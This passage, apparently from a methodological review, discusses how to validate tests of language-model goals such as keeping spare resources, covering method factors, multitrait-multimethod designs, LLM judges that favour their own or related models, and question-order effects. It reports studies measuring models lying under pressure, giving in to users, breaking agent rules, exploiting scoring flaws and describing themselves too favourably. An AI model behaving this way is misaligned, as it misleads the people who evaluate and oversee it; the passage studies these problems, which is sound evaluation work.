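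The training must not teach a format. If researchers instill the goal with multiple-choice examples in which keeping is usually option A, they also instill the habit of choosing A, and the comparison fails. They could instead train on ordinary text about the goal and confirm with an agent task that the model has acquired it. To test the panel version, they would have to repeat the training in several model families, because copies of one model are closely related.

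A deliberately trained goal may also be stronger than one that arises in ordinary training, and so easier to preserve. Training the goal at several strengths would show how weak it can be before the correction erases it.

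## Separating the methods of the tests

The marker correction has to estimate a method factor before removing it. Researchers can avoid this step by measuring the same goal in formats that do not share a method factor. This reduces h, the correlation between the two method factors, to zero, so two tests of one goal should agree less than before. In the earlier worked example, their correlation falls from 0.74 to 0.49, and only a larger drop needs further explanation.

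### Changing the scales for people

People who see the same answer scale repeatedly fall into a routine. Podsakoff and colleagues explain that repetition makes people put less effort into each question, so their answers depend less on the question's content. Changing the scale should interrupt the routine.

The evidence for this is mixed. One analysis compared studies of the relation between employees' helpfulness at work and their performance evaluations. The relation was 39% larger in studies that used the same number of answer points for both measures, enough to turn a correlation of 0.25 into 0.35. But those studies may have differed in other ways, and the same analysis found no effect of sharing a scale format, such as rating agreement or rating frequency. Spector and Nixon (2019) tested whether format affected the correlations between measures of stress. The summary table in the 2024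 review lists their result as no evidence of stronger relations, but the review's text calls it "only mixed support".

In two other studies, helpful and harmful behavior at work were more strongly related when researchers used agreement scales than when they used frequency scales. The scale format evidently mattered, but comparing one type with another provides little evidence about the benefit of mixing them.

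The results may be weak partly because a new scale interrupts a respondent's routine without changing their habits of answering. Podsakoff and colleagues cite evidence that tendencies to agree and to choose extreme answers largely persist through a survey. Someone who agrees with everything will do so on both a five-point scale and a seven-point one. The researchers also warn that a scale has to suit what it measures. Asking how often something happens works well for behavior but less well for attitudes, so a new format can also change what a test measures.

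### What makes two methods different for a language model

The argument about effort may not apply to language models, because researchers often put each question to a model in a new conversation, where no earlier questions can create a routine. The case for the remedy then depends only on h, that is, on whether a model's lean in one format predicts its lean in the other.

Researchers can test whether two formats share response bias by using balanced items in both, estimating each model's bias in each format, and correlating the estimates across the panel of models. If the estimates are reliable and the correlation is near zero, the formats are different methods for those models, at least as far as response bias goes.

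A difference in format that is obvious to a person doesn't reliably show that two tests use separate methods. Suppose a researcher replaces a multiple-choice question about spare computers with a simulated office that has colleagues, emails and a budget. If the software ends each step with a numbered menu, where 1 is to keep the computer and 2 is to return it, the model is still choosing from a list. A tendency to pick the first option could affect both tests.

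Rewording the items is the smallest change, and it may leave such a lean in place. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) gave 17 models and 144 people the original and reworded versions of three questionnaires. Most models kept their answers about as often as people did. Reversing the order of the answer options affected some models much more than rewording did. On a questionnaire about sexism, Qwen 2.5 7B kept 98% of its answers when the prompt ended with a question mark instead of a colon, 55% when the items were reworded, and 19% when the options were reversed. With six options, random answering would give about 17%.

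A reworded item also still shows what it measures. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) reports that matching each questionnaire item to the trait definition closest to its text identified the correct trait for 77% to 81% of items. The same procedure did little better than chance on the response texts used in an alternative measure. A good paraphrase preserves an item's meaning, so it probably preserves this match too. If a model gives guarded answers whenever a question is plainly about sexism, it will do so for every paraphrase.

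Changing the answer format separates the methods further, but what the results can show depends on what varies in the study. In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026), GPT-5.4 played 50 characters in 500 scenarios and chose among three ways of handling their emotions at work. When the researchers replaced the choice with ratings from 1 to 5, every significant correlation between personality and strategy kept its direction. This is good evidence that the forced choice did not create those correlations, but weak evidence about method factors across models, because a bias that one model brings to all 50 characters shifts their scores together without changing the correlations.

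Comparing different models gave the opposite result. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* measured 12 tendencies, such as refusing too readily, in two ways. For each tendency, models rated 20 statements and chose among four possible responses to each of five scenarios. The ratings and the scenario choices ranked the models in unrelated ways, with an average correlation of −0.067. Some of this could be noise, since there were only five scenarios per tendency.

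Translation alone is a poor way to separate methods. It can leave a test's layout unchanged, and a model that favors option A in English may well favor it in French, so answers in two languages may agree because of the shared layout. They may also differ because of the language itself. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Helwe and colleagues in which switching between English, French and Arabic often moved a model's answers to a different part of the political spectrum.

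Changing the type of task is the most thorough way to separate the methods. A model that writes a letter or operates software doesn't use an answer scale, and it may not choose from a list of options either. But the new task has its own method, which can cause as many problems as the old one.

### Three questionnaires and three tasks

Jung and colleagues paired each of their questionnaires with a task closer to ordinary use. They tested 17 models, including open models with one billion to 123 billion parameters and two of Google's Gemini models.

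| Subject | Questionnaire | Task | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Ambivalent Sexism Inventory | Write reference letters for 24 women and 24 men | How much more often stereotypically male words appear in men's letters, and stereotypically female words in women's |
| Racism | Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale | Recommend neighborhoods to Black and white users in ten US cities | How much better off the neighborhoods recommended to white users are |
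| Morality | Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Advise people facing moral dilemmas | Share of advice that supports a value such as fairness or respect for authority |

The questionnaires correlated with one another as theories about people predict. Models that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism (0.47). Respect for authority correlated positively with benevolent sexism, the belief that women need men's protection (0.43), and concern for fairness correlated negatively with hostile sexism (−0.37). With 17 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.48 to be significant at the 5% level, so none of the three is well established on its own.

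The correlations between questionnaires and tasks were negative or weak for every topic. They were negative for sexism and racism, so models that looked less prejudiced on the questionnaire tended to behave worse in the task. The correlations covered 16 models, because one other model was excluded for not following the task instructions well enough.

A method factor could have produced the correlations between questionnaires that Jung and colleagues take as a sign of validity. A simple tendency to agree would not explain the negative correlation between fairness and hostile sexism, since it should raise both scores. A tendency to give socially approved answers would explain it, because it raises fairness scores and lowers hostile sexism scores. It also lowers sexism and racism scores together. The theory and this bias predict correlations with the same signs, so the signs are not evidence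 for one over the other.

### Two readings of a collapsed correlation

When the method changes, a correlation between tests can collapse for two common reasons. The original tests may have agreed because they shared a method. Or the new test may measure something else, in which case the original tests could still be sound.

Details of Jung and colleagues' tasks give some support to the second explanation. Their list of stereotypically female words includes "her" and "him" but not "his". Because "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", a letter about a woman will usually contain more listed words whatever its tone. The 16 models' sexism scores ranged from 1.42 to 1.75, where 1 means no stereotyped difference, and grammar may explain some of the excess above 1.

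The housing task has a different weakness, which is that a model can send white users to richer neighborhoods only if it knows which neighborhoods are richer. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, had a bias score of 0.01, and the 12-billion-parameter version had 2.56. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the score rose from 0.86 for the smallest model to 3.21 for the largest. Jung and colleagues note that larger models within a family tended to do worse on the task and better on the questionnaire. Knowledge may therefore raise the task score, while skill at spotting the approved answer lowers the questionnaire score. If ability had a loading of 0.6 on the task and −0.5 on the questionnaire, it would contribute −0.30 to their correlation. A correlation of 0.20 produced by real prejudice would then become −0.10.

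Jung and colleagues offer two explanations, both involving problems with the questionnaire. Its direct questions about sensitive subjects may trigger safety training that a request for a letter does not, and its closed answer formats may distort the scores.

Before choosing between explanations, researchers should check that the new test is reliable, because noise also lowers correlations. The study of 25 models is useful here. It compared the models' descriptions of themselves with 151 people's ratings of their behavior in open-ended conversations. The average correlation was only 0.09, but the behavior ratings were far from pure noise. Their reliability ranged from 0.31 to 0.62, and they correlated at 0.51 with ratings by LLM judges. Researchers can correct a correlation for unreliability with

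corrected r = r / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

After this correction, the correlations for four of the five traits still lay between −0.18 and 0.26, while the correlation for verbosity rose from 0.40 to 0.71. People's ratings were most reliable for guardedness, a model's tendency to refuse and be cautious, yet these ratings had a correlation of −0.14 with the models' self-descriptions. Noise in the ratings therefore probably doesn't explain that mismatch.

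Reliability includes method variance, so correcting the correlation of 0.49 in the worked example for unreliability gives only 0.49 / 0.74 = 0.66, even though both tests measure the same goal. A corrected correlation below 1 therefore doesn't prove that two tests measure different goals.

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han et al., 2026) provides stronger evidence for the second explanation. The study kept the tasks the same but changed the questions, giving 11 models either broad personality questions or questions about the specific behavior to be tested. A broad question might be whether the model is cautious, and a specific one whether it intends to turn cards over carefully in the upcoming game. Each model was tested about 54 times with different settings and prompts, and the correlations measure how each model's answers and behavior varied together across those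 runs.

| Task | Correlation with specific questions | Best correlation with broad traits |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Giving in to others' opinions | 0.47 | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.07 |

Both sets of questions used rating scales, so a difference between ratings and actions cannot explain the gap. The broad questions were apparently about the wrong thing. In a goal test, therefore, a statement about liking to have plenty of resources may not predict whether a model keeps spare computers, even if both tests are free of response bias.

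However, the questions and the task were in the same conversation, so the models could act in line with answers they had just given. When the two were in separate conversations, the models' answers were no longer related to whether they gave in to others' opinions. The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Over all the tasks, including a fourth on implicit bias, the correlation was 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

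### What a crossed design adds

Suppose two questionnaires about keeping resources correlate at 0.58, and each correlates at only 0.10 with an agent task. The questionnaires might mostly measure format, with trait loadings of 0.14 and method loadings of 0.75, while the agent task measures the goal well, with a trait loading of 0.7. Or the questionnaires might measure the goal well, with trait loadings of 0.7 and method loadings of 0.3, while the agent task has a trait loading of only 0.14, perhaps because it mostly measures a tendency to leave things alone. A fully crossed design, which measures every goal with every method, can help to separate these two explanations.

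The existing correlations cannot distinguish these cases, so the researcher adds a second goal, winning approval, and a third method, in which the model advises a user who faces the same decision. For simplicity, assume the two goals are unrelated, the three methods share nothing, and the advice task has a trait loading of 0.7.

| Pair of tests | If the questionnaires mostly measure format | If the agent task measures something else |
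|---|---|---|
| Two resource questionnaires | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Resource questionnaire and resource agent task | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Resource questionnaire and approval questionnaire | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Resource questionnaire and resource advice task | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| Resource agent task and resource advice task | 0.49 | 0.10 |

The second goal shows how much the questionnaires agree when they have only a format in common. The third method shows which of the two original methods disagrees with the other two. With only two methods, a researcher could detect a strong format effect in the questionnaires but could not tell whether the agent task measures the goal. Both problems can also occur together, in which case the questionnaires would agree across goals and the agent task would not agree with any other measure.

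This works only if the advice task differs enough from the questionnaire. In both, a model says what should be done, while in the agent task it acts. If models talk about resources differently from how they handle them, the questionnaire and the advice task could agree because both measure talk. Researchers could not then tell from the correlations whether to treat talk as a method or as something worth measuring.

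With a single model, a researcher can test each goal with each method and compare the scores directly. Suppose a model keeps resources in 80% of multiple-choice trials and 40% of agent trials, and seeks approval in 75% of multiple-choice trials and 35% of agent trials. Switching from multiple choice to agent trials lowers both scores by 40 percentage points, which suggests that the format affects scores generally. If approval-seeking had stayed at 75% in the agent trials, the researcher would look for a fault in the resource tests, such as an agent task that makes returning a computer unusually easy.

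Jung and colleagues measured the same five values with both a moral questionnaire and an advice task, which gives a small crossed design. In the published advice scores, the correlation between different values averages about 0.27 across 16 models. Without Gemma 3 1B, which scored low on nearly everything, the average is about 0.14, so there is little sign of a strong method factor in the advice task. But the correlations between questionnaire and advice scores for the same value were all negative or weak. Without a third method, it is impossible to tell from these data which of the two measures the values poorly.

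The sexism and racism tests are harder to interpret in this way because each has its own task. Scores on the letter and housing tasks correlate at about 0.10, compared with 0.47 for the two questionnaires. A shared questionnaire format would produce this difference, but it would also appear if the letters partly measure pronouns and the recommendations partly measure knowledge of cities. With so few models, a difference of this size could also easily be chance.

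### A matrix for evaluating language models

Sakhawat and colleagues propose evaluating language models with a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Its rows are three traits: how close a model's answers are to a reference position, whether it can present opposing views, and how stable its answers are. Its columns are four methods: a direct question, a paraphrase, another language, and an assigned persona.

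They treat each answer as a point in a space, such as a map of political positions, and measure distances between points. Paraphrase instability is the average distance of a model's answers from their center when only the wording changes. To judge the effect of language, they divide the average distance between the centers for different languages by this instability:

language effect = distance between languages / paraphrase instability

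If the centers for English and French are 1.5 units apart and English paraphrases also scatter by 1.5 units, the ratio of the two distances is 1, and translation moves the answers no more than rewording does. A ratio of 4 would indicate an effect of language. Researchers could use the same ratio to compare the size of method effects in goal tests by replacing languages with answer formats.

*Coordinates of Capability* does not test the proposal on data and leaves experiments to future work. It also notes that the distances are only as good as the program that turns text into points, that the approach does not suit code or arithmetic, and that filling the matrix requires many queries.

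The design also differs from Campbell and Fiske's in ways that matter for goal tests. Their matrix contains correlations between tests, whereas most cells here contain different kinds of distance, so researchers cannot make the comparisons that separate trait from method. One of the traits, stability, itself measures how much the method matters. All four methods change the prompt, but a multiple-choice test would still be multiple-choice under each of them, so the design does not address the format effects that Desai and colleagues found in benchmarks.

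Researchers have begun to compute such matrices elsewhere. Desai and colleagues had only a partial one, but *EviDial* (2026) has a complete design, with nine symptoms of depression and five protocols for judging whether a symptom can be assessed. Judgments of the same symptom under different protocols correlated at 0.738 on average, and judgments of different symptoms under the same protocol at 0.309. After the researchers subtracted each participant's average, these correlations fell to 0.620 and −0.069. Most of the agreement between symptoms therefore came from differences in participants' overall levels, although subtracting an average also lowers the remaining correlations.

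Designers of goal tests would hope for this pattern, but the paper cautions that the correlations do not establish validity by themselves. The gap between same-symptom and different-symptom correlations was wider in English (0.548 versus 0.054) than in Chinese (0.840 versus 0.512). The two datasets came from different sources and used different instruments, so language may not explain the difference.

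## Separating the sources of scores

The source of a score is the person or system that supplies it, and two goal tests with different formats can share one. If the same LLM judge scores a model's written advice and its work in a simulated office, any tendency of the judge to favor that model affects both scores. Survey researchers have the same problem when one employee answers every question, and they often solve it by getting one of the measures from someone else.

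### A second source in surveys

Suppose researchers want to know whether supportive supervisors have more helpful employees. If employees rate both their supervisor's support and their own helpfulness, those who are in a good mood, want to look good, or believe that support makes people helpful may rate both highly. The researchers can instead ask the supervisor to rate the employees' helpfulness, or use a record such as days absent or units sold, so that an employee's mood affects only one of the two measures.

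Podsakoff and colleagues estimated in 2024 how much the source of scores affects their correlations, using 233 correlations from 59 meta-analyses. They divided the average correlation between measures from the same source by the average between measures from different sources, separately for positive variables, such as job satisfaction, and negative ones, such as burnout.

| Predictor and outcome | Same-source correlation as a share of the different-source one | 20th to 80th percentile |
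|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 165% | 109% to 218% |
| Both negative | 161% | 143% to 181% |
| Positive predictor, negative outcome | 198% | 78% to 281% |
| Negative predictor, positive outcome | 251% | 101% to 348% |

The figures that Podsakoff and colleagues call inflation rates are ratios of same-source to different-source correlations. A figure of 100% would mean that the source made no difference, and 165% means that a correlation of 0.20 between different sources would be 0.33 within one source. A high ratio can reflect a small difference, since 251% could describe a rise from about 0.04 to 0.10. The range in the third row extends below 100%, so some relations were weaker when both measures came from the same source.

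The ratios also don't measure method bias alone, because the second rater may know less. For example, a supervisor may rarely see an employee help a colleague. Podsakoff and colleagues acknowledge that observers may lack the ability or opportunity to see the relevant behavior, and that attitudes and intentions may not show in behavior. In the measurement equation, a poorly informed rater's scores have a low trait loading, which lowers the correlation even if there was no shared error to remove.

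Suppose two traits correlate at 0.5, and employees' ratings of both have trait loadings of 0.7 and method loadings of 0.4. The two ratings correlate at 0.245 + 0.16 = 0.405. If an equally well-informed supervisor supplies one of them, the correlation is 0.245, so the same-source correlation is 165% of the different-source correlation. If there is no method factor but the supervisor's trait loading is only 0.42, the same-source correlation is 0.245 and the different-source correlation is 0.7 × 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.147, for a ratio of 167%. Method bias alone can therefore produce nearly the same ratio as a less informed supervisor alone.

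### The model and its scorer

An employee and a supervisor can both report on the same employee. In a goal test, the two sources have different jobs: the model acts, and the scorer turns what it did into a number. The method part of the measurement equation therefore splits in two:

X = tG + aA + sS + e

Here A is a habit of the acting model, such as leaving things alone, and S is how favorably the scorer treats that model. If G, A and S are unrelated, two tests with the same scorer correlate at

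r = t₁t₂g + a₁a₂ + s₁s₂

Using a different scorer for the second test removes the last term if the two scorers don't favor the same models. It leaves a₁a₂ in place, because both scorers rate behavior that the model's habits have already shaped. Using a different acting model would remove a₁a₂, but it would also remove the goal, which belongs to the first model. Researchers therefore have to reduce the effect of the model's habits by changing the test itself, for example its answer format.

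In a self-report questionnaire, the model is both the subject and the rater, since its description of itself is the score. Having someone else score its behavior separates these roles.

A scorer, like an answer format, affects correlations across a panel of models only if it treats some models differently from others, so equal leniency toward every model doesn't change the correlations.

Researchers who test language models have one advantage over survey researchers, which is that any number of scorers can read the same transcripts. This makes it possible to separate a scorer's favoritism from another scorer's ignorance. Have scorers A and B each score both tests, and write r(A, B) for the correlation between A's scores on the first test and B's scores on the second. If neither scorer favors particular models, then

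r(A, A) × r(B, B) = r(A, B) × r(B, A)

Both sides contain the same four loadings, one for each scorer on each test, so the equation holds even if B's scores track the transcripts much less closely than A's. Suppose that what the transcripts show correlates at 0.5 between the two tests, and that A's loadings are both 0.8 and B's are both 0.5. A's two sets of scores then correlate at 0.32, B's at 0.125, and each mixed pair at 0.20, so 0.32 × 0.125 and 0.20 × 0.20 both equal 0.04.

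If A also favors certain models on both tests, and this adds 0.16 to the correlation between its scores, r(A, A) rises to 0.48 and the left side rises to 0.06. Dividing 0.04 by B's 0.125 gives 0.32, the correlation A would have produced without favoritism. The calculation assumes that B favors no models and that the two scorers' errors are unrelated. It also needs a large panel, because products of small correlations are imprecise.

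### People, judges and programs

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* lets readers compare three kinds of scorer. Three LLM judges rated 2,500 responses to everyday requests, 151 people rated 300 of them, and a program counted features such as words and refusal phrases.

The human raters often disagreed about single responses. Their agreement ranged from 0.18 for responsiveness to 0.43 for guardedness, where 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging many ratings per model made the scores more reliable, but needing that many ratings limits how much of a large test battery people can score.

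LLM judges can score everything, but they may agree with one another because they make the same mistake. The judges' ratings of verbosity, which was supposed to mean unrequested elaboration, correlated at 0.87 with response word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. If judges respond to length similarly on two goal tests, wordy models will get similar scores on both for a reason unrelated to their goals.

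A program applies its rule the same way every time, so it cannot favor a developer's models unless the rule does. But the rule may be wrong. The study did not use the count of refusal phrases because it correlated at −0.42 with people's ratings of how guarded the models were, meaning that models that used more of these phrases tended to seem less guarded. In the test about spare computers, a program can check whether the model returned a computer, but not whether a model that kept one did so on purpose or because it misunderstood the command.

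The most worrying result concerns responsiveness, a broad factor covering adapting to the user, organizing answers well and engaging with the request. Models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's ratings. Researchers with only the judges' ratings would have concluded that the questionnaire worked fairly well. Favoritism toward related models is an unlikely explanation, since no judge rated models from its own developer. Length and formatting don't explain the result either, because the correlation with the judges' ratings remained after controlling for them. Models and judges may have learned the same picture of a good assistant, which the models use to describe themselves and the judges use to assess others.

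However, the evidence for a real difference is weak. It comes from one test on 25 models, with a p-value of 0.042 and no correction for multiple comparisons. The questionnaire has five factors, and the simplest correction for five comparisons would require a p-value below 0.01. For verbosity, the difference went the other way, and the correlation was 0.40 with people's ratings and 0.20 with the judges'. People's ratings of responsiveness were also noisy, though correcting for unreliability raises the correlation of 0.18 only to 0.26.

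Judges' scores correlated at 0.53 with self-reports and at 0.59 with people's ratings. If all three sets of scores reflected a single trait and nothing else systematic, self-reports and people's ratings should correlate at no less than 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. The observed correlation was 0.18, but the difference is within sampling error. The study therefore gives researchers a reason to check judges against people, but it doesn't establish that judges and self-reports share a bias.

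### Judges that favor their relatives

A judge may give its own family's models high scores simply because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading it can be to treat such scores as evidence of bias. Judges from four families of open-weight models chose between pairs of answers to 194 prompts, and no judge scored its own answers. The table shows the average support each family received, where 1 would mean winning every comparison. The last column follows from the others, because each judge's support for the four families must add up to 2.

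| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other three judges | Its judge's support for other families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.486 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.460 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.486 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.501 |

The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.16 more support than other families' answers, while the Yi judge showed no preference for Yi. But judges from the other families, on average, also gave Qwen's answers the most support and Yi's the least. Comparing the first two columns keeps the answers the same and changes only the judge. By that measure, the Qwen and Yi judges each favored their own family by 0.076, and the four differences ranged from 0.034 to 0.084.

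Judges may favor answers from related models partly because the text is familiar. They assigned about twice the probability to each token, a word or part of a word, in a relative's answer as in an unrelated model's answer. Controlling for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't claim that familiarity causes the preference, but if it does, removing the model's name from a transcript won't reduce the preference much.

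Newer models show the same problem when they judge their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each one. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 positions on average. Revealing the models' names reduced this preference by about 0.09 positions. In simulated consultations with patients, the preference was about half as large.

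Precise scoring criteria don't solve the problem either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested judges on requirements that a program could verify. On a coding benchmark, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to miss a failed requirement in its own code as in an unrelated model's. Its verdicts were 97% accurate overall, so high accuracy doesn't rule out this bias. Some of the bias may arise because a model that overlooks a bug while writing code can overlook it again while judging. The cause makes little difference for source separation, because the writer and the judge make the same error either way.

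Judges differ in whether they favor related models. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato et al., 2025) used human ratings to adjust for the quality of answers and found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored themselves and related models, but Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. In a small comparison in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges raised the win rates of smaller related models by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points, while a Qwen judge lowered a related model's win rate by 2.8. Researchers therefore need to measure the preference of each judge they use.

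These studies measured judgments of quality. A judge that prefers a related model's prose might still be impartial about whether that model hoards computers. If the preference does carry over to goal tests, its effect on correlations depends on how many models in the panel are related to the judge. When a judge adds d points to the scores of a proportion p of the models on both tests, it adds p(1 − p)d² to the covariance between the tests. If a quarter of the panel is related to the judge and the bonus is 8 points, the added covariance is 0.25 × 0.75 × 64 = 12. For two unrelated tests whose scores would otherwise have a standard deviation of 10 points, the bonus raises each variance from 100 to 112 and the correlation from 0 to 12 / 112 = 0.11. That is a modest error for a panel, but for a researcher assessing one of the related models, both scores would be 8 points too high.

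Researchers can avoid having judges score models related to them, as the 25-model study did, but different models then have different judges. If one judge is unusually strict, the models related to it get higher scores on every test because it doesn't score them, and they look similar for that reason. To correct for this, researchers can estimate each judge's strictness from the models that all the judges scored.

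Another precaution is to combine several judges. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Adding judges helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of n judges correlate at ρ on average, the judges are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges had an average error correlation of 0.206, which makes them worth 3.5. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.391, and nine judges were worth 2.2. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth no more than about five in the first case and 2.6 in the second.

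*Agreement Overstates Evidence* also reports that changing the judges' family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. Some of these errors probably come from items that are hard for any judge, and a mistake that affects all the tested models equally doesn't make two goal tests agree. But a preference that every judge shares, such as one for long answers, does make them agree, and a vote among LLM judges won't remove it. Scoring one test with LLM judges and the other with people or a program is a better safeguard.

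### Copies, checkpoints and other models

A researcher might also look for a second source among the models. In studies of teams, researchers sometimes split a team at random and ask half its members about their leader and the other half about the team's performance. Podsakoff and colleagues describe this as a way to reduce same-source bias. It works because the two halves are different people, with different moods and habits.

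Running two copies of a language model resembles this design but lacks its main benefit. If each copy takes one of the two resource tests, neither can match its answers to the other's, and separate random seeds prevent one lucky draw from affecting both tests. But the copies have the same weights, so they share a lean toward option A and a tendency to leave things alone, and the term a₁a₂ is as large as before. Having one copy score the other's transcript doesn't solve the problem either, as the studies of self-preference show.

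A checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, may have a different goal from the final model. If an earlier checkpoint returns the computers and the final model keeps them, training may have changed the goal, a habit or both. If both behave the same way, they may share a habit from earlier training. Checkpoints are therefore useful for studying how behavior changes, but they don't provide independent evidence of the final model's goal.

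Other developers' models might seem more promising, since their weights and training are different. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared several ways to predict a model's behavior. It tested nine models, three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, on nine evaluations of behavior such as giving in to users, lying under pressure and breaking rules as an agent. Each evaluation covered many situations. For example, the one on giving in measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer after a user objected, and treated each school or academic subject as a separate situation. The study correlated the predicted and measured rates across situations.

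| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model's report about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's report about itself, after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the items | 0.28 |
| Other models' average report about themselves, after seeing the items | 0.35 |
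| Other models' average measured behavior | 0.53 |

Other models' behavior predicted a model's behavior much better than the model's own report did, because many situations affect most models in similar ways. Classmates' results can similarly show which exam questions a student is likely to get wrong. The other models are still not a second source of evidence about the model, since they never observed it and their average would be the same whatever it did.

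The correlation also doesn't reflect how often a model does something overall. Suppose other models keep spare computers in 70%, 50% and 30% of trials in three scenarios, and the model under study keeps them in 90%, 70% and 50%. The correlation is perfect because the same scenarios encourage keeping them in both cases. But the model under study keeps the computers 20 percentage points more often in every scenario, and that difference might indicate an unusually strong goal.

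Blandfort and Pawar therefore use the other models' average to estimate how much of a model's behavior is its own. They calculate

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's behavior and the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation that the noise in the measurements would allow. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 56%. It was about 4% on a test of ability and 10% on a test of exploiting flaws in how tasks are scored, but it reached about 97% on evaluations of whether agents follow policy. On one of these, the other models' average correlated with a model's behavior at −0.09. The estimates depend on which models are in the panel, but they suggest that other models are a poor guide to the kind of behavior in which models differ most.

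After controlling for the other models' average, a model's self-report correlated only weakly with its behavior, at 0.04 when the report was based on a description and 0.12 when the model had seen the items. Models also predicted rates of harmful behavior that were, on average, 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Two self-report tests of harmful goals could therefore agree because a model describes itself too favorably on both.

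An outside model predicted better when it had a record of the particular model's behavior. Claude Sonnet 4 was given each model's measured rates in some situations and predicted its rates in others, with an average correlation of 0.28. The models' own predictions from the same records reached 0.19. Unlike the average of other models, Claude Sonnet 4's predictions drew on evidence about the particular model, so they could serve as a second source, subject to the same checks for favoritism and shared errors as any other LLM judge's.

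## Separating tests in time and context

Survey researchers can't always get their two measures from different sources, because only the respondent can report an attitude or an act of sabotage that nobody saw. In such cases, researchers often take both measures from the same person, days or weeks apart.

When one question immediately follows another, people answer the second with the first in mind. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) describes a 1997 Gallup poll that asked whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest. Gore was called honest by 68% of people who rated him first and 60% of those who had just rated Clinton. Clinton's figure was 50% when he came first and 57% when he came second. The difference between the two men was 18 points when each was rated first and 3 points when each was rated second.

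A delay should weaken such effects for three reasons. People forget their earlier answers, so they cannot match them. They also feel less need to be consistent. And a mood that affected the first set of answers has usually passed by the second.

### What a delay does to people's answers

Podsakoff and colleagues estimated the effect of timing in 2024 from 236 correlations in 33 meta-analyses. As with sources, 100% would mean no difference.

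| Predictor and outcome | Same-time correlation as a share of the different-time one | 20th to 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 121% | 108% to 165% |
| Both negative | 144% | 79% to 147% |
| Positive predictor, negative outcome | 94% | 84% to 109% |
| Negative predictor, positive outcome | 122% | 88% to 146% |

These effects are smaller than those of source, where every average was above 160%. Three of the four ranges extend below 100%, so some relations were stronger after a delay. One likely reason for the weaker effect is that a delay does not remove the influence of lasting habits, such as agreeing with every statement.

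The length of the delay matters too. In studies that Podsakoff and colleagues cite, delays of three weeks to a month reduced correlations appreciably, but a delay of an hour did not. In an unpublished experiment, Rubenstein and colleagues tried to get the same benefit by putting a distracting task in the middle of a survey. They counted the task as a success if it reduced a correlation as much as using a second source or a two-week gap did. Of 39 relations, none met this standard with a five-minute task, 20 did with a 7.5-minute task, and only 12 did with a ten-minute task. It is hard to see why a longer task would work less well, so these results need replication.

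Putting even a few other questions between two items can help. Weijters and colleagues compared pairs of survey items placed next to each other with pairs at least six items apart. Placing items together raised the correlation from 0.04 to 0.09 for unrelated items, from 0.35 to 0.62 for items with similar meanings, and from −0.26 to −0.06 for items with opposite meanings, as if people tended to repeat their last answer. The increase was much smaller for unrelated items, so an unrelated marker would miss most of this effect.

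The main objection to a delay is that the trait may change in the meantime. To include this in the measurement equation, add an occasion factor, meaning anything that affects all of a person's answers in one sitting, with loadings o₁ and o₂. Let w be the fraction of the relation between the traits that survives the delay. Then

same time: r = t₁t₂g + m₁m₂ + o₁o₂

different times: r = t₁t₂gw + m₁m₂

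Suppose the trait term is 0.245 and there is no lasting method factor. If a passing mood adds 0.05, the correlation is 0.295 in one sitting and 0.245 after a delay, a ratio of 120%. If there is no mood effect but w is 0.83, the correlation falls from 0.245 to 0.203 after the delay, again a ratio of 120%. The percentages in the table could therefore reflect bias, real change or both.

### A fresh context instead of a delay

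A language model's context is the text it receives before it answers, including any earlier conversation. *QSTN* (2025) describes software that can give a model a questionnaire in three ways: all the questions in one prompt, one question after another in the same conversation, or each question in a new context. When each question has a new context, the model has no earlier answers to match, and earlier exchanges can't influence how it responds.

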